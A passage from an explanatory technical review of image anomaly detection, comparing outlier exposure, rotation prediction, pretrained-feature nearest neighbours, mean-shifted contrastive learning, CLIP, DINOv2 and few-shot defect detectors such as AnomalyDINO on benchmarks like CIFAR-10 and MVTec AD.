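| Classifier with focal loss, 2019 | Yes | 87.3% | 56.1% |
| Classifier with focal loss, re-run | Yes | 95.8% | 97.5% |
| Classifier with ordinary cross-entropy | Yes | 96.1% | 97.7% |
| Hypersphere classifier | Yes | 95.9% | 97.3% |

In the re-run, the focal-loss classifier beats the self-supervised detector on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, whereas the 2019 baseline lost on eight. Even CSI, at 94.3%, scores below the ordinary classifier overall, although it leads slightly on cars and by one point on horses.

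Combining the rotation and translation tasks with outlier exposure gave 95.6%, half a point lower than a plain classifier trained on the same outliers. The gap means little because the networks differ, but these results don't suggest that the auxiliary tasks add much once a developer has suitable outliers.

Ruff and colleagues also list the 85.7% on ImageNet-30 among the results obtained with outliers. But Hendrycks and colleagues describe no outliers in that detector's training, so the 12-point lead is over a method that lacked the classifier's huge collection of other photographs.

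#### Why the baseline improved

Ruff and colleagues say they are unsure why the original baseline did so badly, and that its code is not public. Their experiments rule out several explanations. They used the same images, and changing the focal loss's main setting made little difference. They used the same network as Hendrycks and colleagues on ImageNet-30 and a much smaller one, with only three convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10, so the original network was not too weak.

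They suggest that the mix of images in each training batch may be responsible. Each of their batches combined 128 normal images with 128 outliers. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, against almost 80 million outliers. Drawing batches of 128 at random from the combined set would put a normal image in only about one batch in 125, so the network would train on very few normal images. It would train on even fewer with ImageNet-30, which has 1,300 normal images per class. Hendrycks and colleagues do not report how they mixed their batches, so this explanation remains a guess.

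Data augmentation is another possible explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues cropped and mirrored their CIFAR-10 images, while Ruff and colleagues also varied the colours and added noise. For the hypersphere classifier, turning off all augmentation lowered the mean AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 96.1% to 91.8%. That is a large drop, but 91.8% is still above 87.3%. The two groups also used different optimisers, the procedures that update the network's weights.

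### How few outliers are enough

An ordinary classifier trained with 128 random outliers, rather than millions, was competitive with the self-supervised detectors of the time on CIFAR-10, and with 64 it beat them on ImageNet-30. Training on a single class of outliers also worked surprisingly well. Ruff and colleagues describe a network that learns to tell cars from beavers and then detects other objects among cars, although the test contains no beavers.

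*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) extended these experiments after CSI had set a higher benchmark. A classifier needed 256 random outliers to beat the best earlier results on the ImageNet test. With one well-chosen outlier it reached 79.3%, compared with 65.3% for the 2019 detector that used rotation prediction alone. But a developer who has no examples of the anomalies cannot easily tell which outlier will work best. Random crops and colour changes also turn the one picture into many slightly different ones during training.

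Ruff and colleagues think a single photograph is so informative because it contains detail at many scales, from fine textures to whole objects. To test this, they blurred the outliers to remove the fine detail, and detection got worse quickly, even with slight blur. But they blurred only the outliers, so another possible explanation is that the network could separate them from the normal images by sharpness and learn nothing about objects. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich had seen something similar when they used noisy images as outliers and the network memorised the noise.

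#### The hypersphere classifier

With very few outliers, the form of the classifier matters. An ordinary classifier divides its feature space with a flat boundary, so an unfamiliar image that lands far out on the normal side looks extremely normal. The hypersphere classifier of Ruff and colleagues instead counts only a region around a central point as normal. If φ(x) is the network's output for image x, the loss is

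‖φ(x)‖² for a normal image, and −log(1 − exp(−‖φ(x)‖²)) for an outlier.

The first part pulls normal images towards zero, and the second pushes outliers away from it, but only while they are close. An outlier at a distance of 0.1 has a loss of 4.61, and one at a distance of 2 has a loss of 0.02, so moving it further barely reduces the loss. The anomaly score is the squared distance from zero. Ruff and colleagues got better results with a version of the distance that grows more slowly for distant images.

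Liznerski and colleagues found that this kind of detector does better than an ordinary classifier when there are fewer than 32 outliers, or when the outliers reveal little about the anomalies. On handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, it needed just one outlier to be competitive, while ordinary classifiers needed many.

#### Where random photographs do not help

Outlier exposure works so well on these tests partly because the outliers and the anomalies are both ordinary photographs of objects. The training outliers exclude the test classes, but they still show the network what other objects look like. Liznerski and colleagues found that random photographs were not very informative in tests on textures and the product defects of MVTec AD. Altered copies of normal images, such as CutPaste's pasted strips, are more useful there because they differ from a normal product in only one small area.

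Varied normal data also makes the task harder. When Liznerski and colleagues treated many classes as normal and only one as anomalous, the detectors needed more outliers to reach their best performance.

In the labelled setting of OpenOOD v1.5, rotation prediction beats outlier exposure on far anomalies by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 7.0 on CIFAR-100 and 3.5 on ImageNet-200. Outlier exposure leads on near anomalies by 2.1, 11.9 and about 3 points respectively. Zhang and colleagues chose photographs of objects as training outliers, and these resemble the near anomalies much more than the digits or textures in the far group. A developer who expects unfamiliar objects would do better with outlier exposure, but rotation prediction is the safer of the two if the anomalies may not resemble any available outlier data.

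## Comparisons with large pretrained models

Outlier exposure needs a large collection of photographs during training. A developer can also use such a collection indirectly, by downloading a network already trained on it. *PANDA* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) showed that features from an ordinary ImageNet classifier, with no further training, average 92.5% on one-class CIFAR-10. The rotation and translation network of Hendrycks and colleagues, trained on the normal class itself, had reached 90.1%.

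### Nearest neighbours in pretrained features

Reiss and colleagues call their simplest detector DN2, for "deep nearest neighbours". It has no auxiliary task and works in three steps:

1. Run every normal training image through the pretrained network and take the features from the last layer before the classifier.
2. Store these features.
3. Run the new image through the same network, find the k stored images with the closest features, and use the average distance to them as the anomaly score.

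They set k to 2. Suppose the network produces only two features, and the stored ships lie at (2, 1), (2, 3) and (6, 2). A new ship at (2, 2) is 1 away from each of its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 1. A tulip at (2, 8) is 5 and 7 away from its two nearest neighbours, so it scores the average, 6.

The table compares DN2 with the rotation and translation network on nine one-class tests. DIOR consists of objects cut out of aerial photographs.

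| Normal data | Training images per class | Rotation and translation | DN2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 90.1% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-100 superclasses | 2,500 | 80.1% | 94.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6,000 | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| Cats and dogs | 10,000 | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| DIOR | 649 | 73.3% | 93.0% |
| MVTec AD | 242 | 65.5% | 86.5% |
| White blood cells | 59 | 57.7% | 87.4% |
| Bird species | 30 | 64.4% | 95.3% |
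| Flower species | 10 | 65.9% | 94.1% |

DN2 outperforms the rotation network on every dataset, and by the most where training images are scarce. A network can learn little about flowers from ten photographs, whereas DN2 only has to store them. But the rotation network is a weak baseline on several of these datasets, because blood cells under a microscope and objects seen from the air have no usual orientation. On the blood cells, even a support vector machine on raw pixels did better than rotation, at 75.4%. On MVTec AD, CutPaste later reached 95.2%, well above DN2, by training only on images of the products.

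DN2's results also depend on which network supplies the features. In later tests on CIFAR-10, *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection* (Reiss and Hoshen, 2021) reports 85.6% with a DenseNet, 89.3% with an EfficientNet and 95.7% with a vision transformer. *OODformer* (2021) also averages 95.7%, using an ImageNet-pretrained transformer and the Mahalanobis score. Sohn and colleagues had measured only 80.0% for their ImageNet network on the same test. Results with pretrained features therefore range from clearly worse than rotation prediction to better than CSI.

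### Adapting the features to the normal class

Reiss and colleagues tried to improve already good pretrained features by training the last two blocks of the network further on the normal images, moving their features closer to their average feature vector c. With this objective, the network can collapse and output c for every image. Stopping after a fixed number of steps usually prevented collapse, but on cats and dogs the detector then scored 91.9%, worse than without the extra training.

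Their preferred remedy penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for classifying ImageNet. The loss is

Σₓ ‖ψ(x) − c‖² + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²,

where ψ(x) is the feature vector of a normal image, θᵢ is a weight of the network, θᵢ⁰ is its value before adaptation, and Fᵢ is the average squared gradient of the ImageNet loss with respect to that weight. A large Fᵢ means that small changes to the weight would affect classification strongly, so the penalty holds it in place. With this loss the mean AUROC rose from 92.5% to 96.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.0% to 97.3% on cats and dogs, while on CIFAR-100 it stayed at 94.1%.

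Reiss and Hoshen then found that most of the CIFAR-10 gain was available without further training. DN2 measures plain distance, which depends on both the length and the direction of the feature vectors. Comparing only directions raised the score from 92.5% to 95.8%. In CSI, however, length was more useful than direction. The training data probably explains the difference. A CSI network trained only on ships tends to produce short vectors for images of frogs, but an ImageNet network has trained on frogs too. Reiss and Hoshen interpret the length of its vectors as confidence in the predicted class, which is a poor indicator of whether the image is normal.

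#### Contrastive learning around a new centre

Adapting the pretrained features further with contrastive learning made them worse almost immediately. Pretrained features already place images of one class in nearly the same direction from the origin, so training pushed them apart. Sohn and colleagues had described the same problem for networks trained from scratch. Reiss and Hoshen also found that training did not make two altered copies of an image more similar in feature space.

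"Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection" measures angles from the centre of the normal data. It scales each feature vector to length one, subtracts the average c of the training vectors, and applies the usual contrastive loss to the result. For example, two ships with features (0.98, 0.2) and (0.98, −0.2) have a cosine similarity of 0.92. If c is (0.98, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 0.2) and (0, −0.2), whose similarity is −1. These ships are already far apart under the loss, so training can mainly bring the altered copies of each image closer together.

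The table compares this mean-shifted loss with CSI. CSI trains a ResNet-18 from scratch, and the other two columns start from ImageNet weights.

| Normal data | CSI | Mean-shifted, ResNet-18 | Mean-shifted, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 500 training images | 88.1% | 93.8% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 200 training images | 81.3% | 93.1% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-100 superclasses | 89.6% | 94.4% | 96.4% |
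| Cats and dogs | 86.3% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| DIOR | 78.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| MVTec AD | 63.6% | 85.0% | 87.2% |

With networks of the same size and all 5,000 training images, pretraining adds only half a point on CIFAR-10. Most of the field had measured its progress on this test, where pretraining helps least. The advantage grows quickly with less data or more varied classes. Pretrained methods also gain from larger networks, whereas CSI scored 94.3% whether its ResNet had 18, 50 or 152 layers. A vision transformer with the mean-shifted loss reached 98.6%.

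Self-supervised training on the target data can still improve results with pretrained features. On one-class CIFAR-10, comparing pretrained features by direction scores 95.8%, and training with the mean-shifted loss, which is self-supervised, adds 1.4 points. The gain is larger when nine unlabelled CIFAR-10 classes are normal and the tenth is anomalous. In that test, rotation and translation prediction scored 76.7%, CSI 79.0%, and pretrained features compared by direction 80.4%, which the mean-shifted loss raised to 85.3%. In a network trained from scratch, the same loss does no better than ordinary contrastive learning, so its benefit depends on starting with good features.

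### Rotation prediction from pretrained weights

Both groups found that combining pretraining with rotation prediction hurt performance, although better features ought to make the rotation score more useful. Starting from ImageNet weights lowered the CIFAR-10 average of the rotation and translation network from 90.1% to 86.6%, and that of CSI from 94.3% to 89.5%.

Reiss and colleagues compared how often the network predicted the correct rotation for normal images and for anomalies.

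| Starting weights | Normal images | Anomalies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.0% | 51.6% | 42.4 points |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 92.3% | 61.3% | 31.0 points |

The anomaly score relies on the network failing to recognise the rotation of unfamiliar objects, but a pretrained network recognises it more often. The paper gives the example of a network trained on deer, which can learn that antlers point upwards or that the sky is at the top. Only the second cue also works for a horse, and a pretrained network more readily picks up general cues like this. According to the paper, pretraining also improved performance on the task for normal images, but its table shows an improvement only for horizontal shifts, and rotation accuracy fell slightly.

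This experiment supports Golan and El-Yaniv's explanation of why the tasks work, which depends on the network failing on unfamiliar objects. It is evidence against the idea that a rotation score improves whenever the underlying features do. It is weaker evidence about rotation prediction as a way to train features, because both detectors use the rotation predictions in their scores. A pretrained network could in principle learn from rotation prediction and then score images by nearest neighbours.

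A different auxiliary task can improve a pretrained network, as CutPaste did on MVTec AD, although its gain nearly vanished with stronger starting features.

### Near anomalies in the labelled setting

Detecting CIFAR-10 images as anomalies, with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, had long been among the hardest standard tests. The contrastive method of Winkens and colleagues reached 78.3%, and the best result before 2021 was about 85%. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) raised this to 96.2% in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They fine-tuned a vision transformer to classify CIFAR-100 and scored images by Mahalanobis distance. The transformer had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with many more categories than the usual thousand.

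They tried several other networks in the same way. All but one of those in the table learned from labelled ImageNet-21k images before fine-tuning.

| Pretrained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, a ResNet with 50 layers | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| BiT, a wider ResNet with 101 layers | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
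| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| Vision transformer combined with a ResNet | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained without labels | 89.0% | 88.8% | 81.3% |

Neither pretraining on a huge collection nor using a transformer is enough by itself for good anomaly detection. The smaller ResNet did worse than the best earlier detector, and the larger one classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than the plain transformer but detected anomalies over five points worse. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues compared networks trained only on ImageNet-1K and found that the transformers were no better at detection than a ResNet-50, although they were about five points more accurate at classification. They suspect that the usual scoring methods suit ResNets better.

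Fort and colleagues also tested themselves on telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, and estimated human performance at 96%. Their version of the task was easier because they only had to remember the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

The bottom two rows of the table concern self-supervision. The network in the last row was pretrained with DINO, a method that uses no labels. It beat every earlier detector on this pair, but a network pretrained with labels did 4.3 points better at nearly the same classification accuracy. Labels in pretraining therefore still seemed to matter in 2021.

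### CLIP and DINOv2

Zhang and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison with newer models, using ImageNet-1K as the normal data. They compared three classifiers built on transformers of the same size. The first was an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet-1K. The second was CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures to match images with text and can classify an image by comparing it with the class names. The third was DINOv2, a larger successor to DINO. They froze its features and trained only a linear layer on the ImageNet labels.

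CLIP was much better than the ordinary classifier on far anomalies, but results on near ones were mixed. CLIP was tested only with simple scores, MSP and the maximum logit, because most detectors do not work with CLIP used in this way. DINOv2 beat the ordinary classifier in every comparison, on near and far anomalies and in classification accuracy. Its pretraining also used far more images, so the comparison does not show that learning without labels is better than learning with them. Still, DINOv2's results show that the deficit Fort and colleagues measured for the earlier DINO is not a general weakness of self-supervised features.

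CLIP can also use a description of the anomalies. Fort and colleagues gave it the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as labels alongside the CIFAR-100 ones, without showing it any training images, and got 94.8% on the difficult pair. This approach does not help with anomalies the developer did not anticipate.

Rotation prediction has declined, but self-supervised models such as DINOv2 now supply many of the features that detectors use. DINOv2 trains a student network to predict a teacher network's output for a different crop of the same image, and adds a task based on reconstructing patches. As in rotation prediction, the training targets come from the images themselves, but the tasks are more elaborate and the training set is a vast general collection rather than a few thousand target images. On the one-class tests above, pretrained features outperformed rotation prediction, and adding rotation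 prediction to them reduced performance.

### Defects from a single normal image

The change is most visible in factory inspection. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) describe nearest-neighbour scoring as the dominant practical approach there, with large pretrained models giving the best results.

DN2 compares features of whole images, and a small scratch may barely change them. *AnomalyDINO* (Damm, Laszkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares patches. It uses DINOv2, which produces a feature vector for each patch of 14×14 pixels. The detector stores the vectors from one or a few normal images. For each patch of a new image, it finds the nearest stored vector and measures the distance as one minus the cosine similarity. The image's anomaly score is the average of the largest 1% of these distances.

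An image of 448×448 pixels has 1,024 patches, so the score depends on about ten of them. If a scratch covers ten patches at a distance of 0.6 and the rest of the image is at 0.1, the score is 0.6, while the average over all patches is about 0.105. Using ten patches rather than the single worst one makes the score less sensitive to an odd patch that has no counterpart in the reference image. For some products the detector also masks out the background, where harmless variation could cause false alarms.

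AnomalyDINO reached an AUROC of 96.6% on MVTec AD with no training and only one normal image per product. The best earlier one-image result was 93.1%. CutPaste scored slightly lower than AnomalyDINO, even though it was trained on the full set of normal images for each product.

*SubspaceAD* goes without the stored patches. It applies principal component analysis to the patch features of the normal images, which finds the directions in which they vary most, and keeps enough of these to cover 99% of the variation. The score of a patch x is its squared distance from the space they span,

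‖(x − μ) − CCᵀ(x − μ)‖²,

where μ is the average normal patch and the columns of C are the directions kept. If normal patches vary only along the first of two features around an average of (0, 0), a patch at (6, 0) scores 0 and one at (0, 2) scores 4. The detector needs less than a megabyte per product. From a single normal image it reached 97.1% on MVTec AD and 93.2% on VisA.

Both detectors add rotated copies of the reference image to the normal data, whereas CSI pushes rotated copies away from the originals. *SubspaceAD* uses 30 rotated copies per image. This suits screws, which lie at any angle, but Damm and colleagues warn that it can do harm where a rotated part is itself the defect. *SubspaceAD* turns rotation off for transistors in its main experiments, so it still uses some knowledge of what can go wrong with the product.

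Training on the target data still works best when there is enough of it. Damm and colleagues cite a result of 99.8% on MVTec AD for a method that uses the full training sets. The new detectors are useful because they come within a few points of this with only one photograph.

### Classes the network has already seen

These comparisons have a fairness problem. ImageNet contains ships, trucks, frogs and many breeds of dog. When a detector built on an ImageNet network flags a frog among ships, its stored images include no frogs, but the network has already learned from labelled examples to tell frogs from ships. In the same test, CSI is trained only on ships. The problem is at least as serious for networks trained on ImageNet-21k. It also affects the benchmarks, since one of OpenOOD's near-OOD sets for ImageNet takes its 980 categories from ImageNet-21k.

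Zhang and colleagues apply a stricter rule to outlier exposure than to large pretrained models. They keep the test classes out of the outliers used for training, but they also test CLIP and DINOv2, whose pretraining data they did not choose.

The usual defence of using pretrained models is practical. Reiss and colleagues point out that anyone can download ImageNet weights, that the labels used to train them don't have to relate to the anomalies, and that the same weights can be used for every new task. They consider the best possible score without outside data a question "of mostly pure academic interest". This is a good argument for a developer who has to find frogs among ships, but a weaker one for a developer who wants to know how well the detector will handle something that no large collection contains, because a test on frogs doesn't measure this.

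They also reply that DN2 kept its lead on images unlike those in ImageNet. Its leads on blood cells and aerial photographs are large, but rotation prediction is least likely to work on these images because they have no usual way up, and the blood-cell test has only 62 images per class. DN2 leads by 1.3 points on Fashion-MNIST, where the clothes do have a usual way up and there are plenty of training images.

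Product defects are a better test of the objection, because the ImageNet classes do not separate scratched bottles from intact ones. Whole-image features did poorly on defects compared with CutPaste, which suggests that DN2's success on animals and vehicles depended partly on familiar classes. The patch features of DINOv2 later outperformed CutPaste. DINOv2 may have seen similar products in training, but without defect labels. The ResNets that Fort and colleagues tested also count against a simple version of the objection, because they had trained on the same ImageNet-21k categories as the transformers and still detected CIFAR-10 images much less well.

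A suitable general model may not exist outside photography, which Reiss and colleagues name as the main limitation of their approach. In genomics, Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer without labels and raised the AUROC on a near-OOD test from 66% to 77%, so self-supervision can help there too.

Pretrained features can fail on medical images for another reason. *Pediatric Otoscopy Video Screening with Shift Contrastive Anomaly Detection* (2021) applies the mean-shifted loss to videos of children's ears. The features of normal and abnormal images stayed close together even after training, which the paper attributes to how little the images differ. The differences would be just as small for a network trained from scratch on these videos, so this failure is not evidence that such a network would do better.
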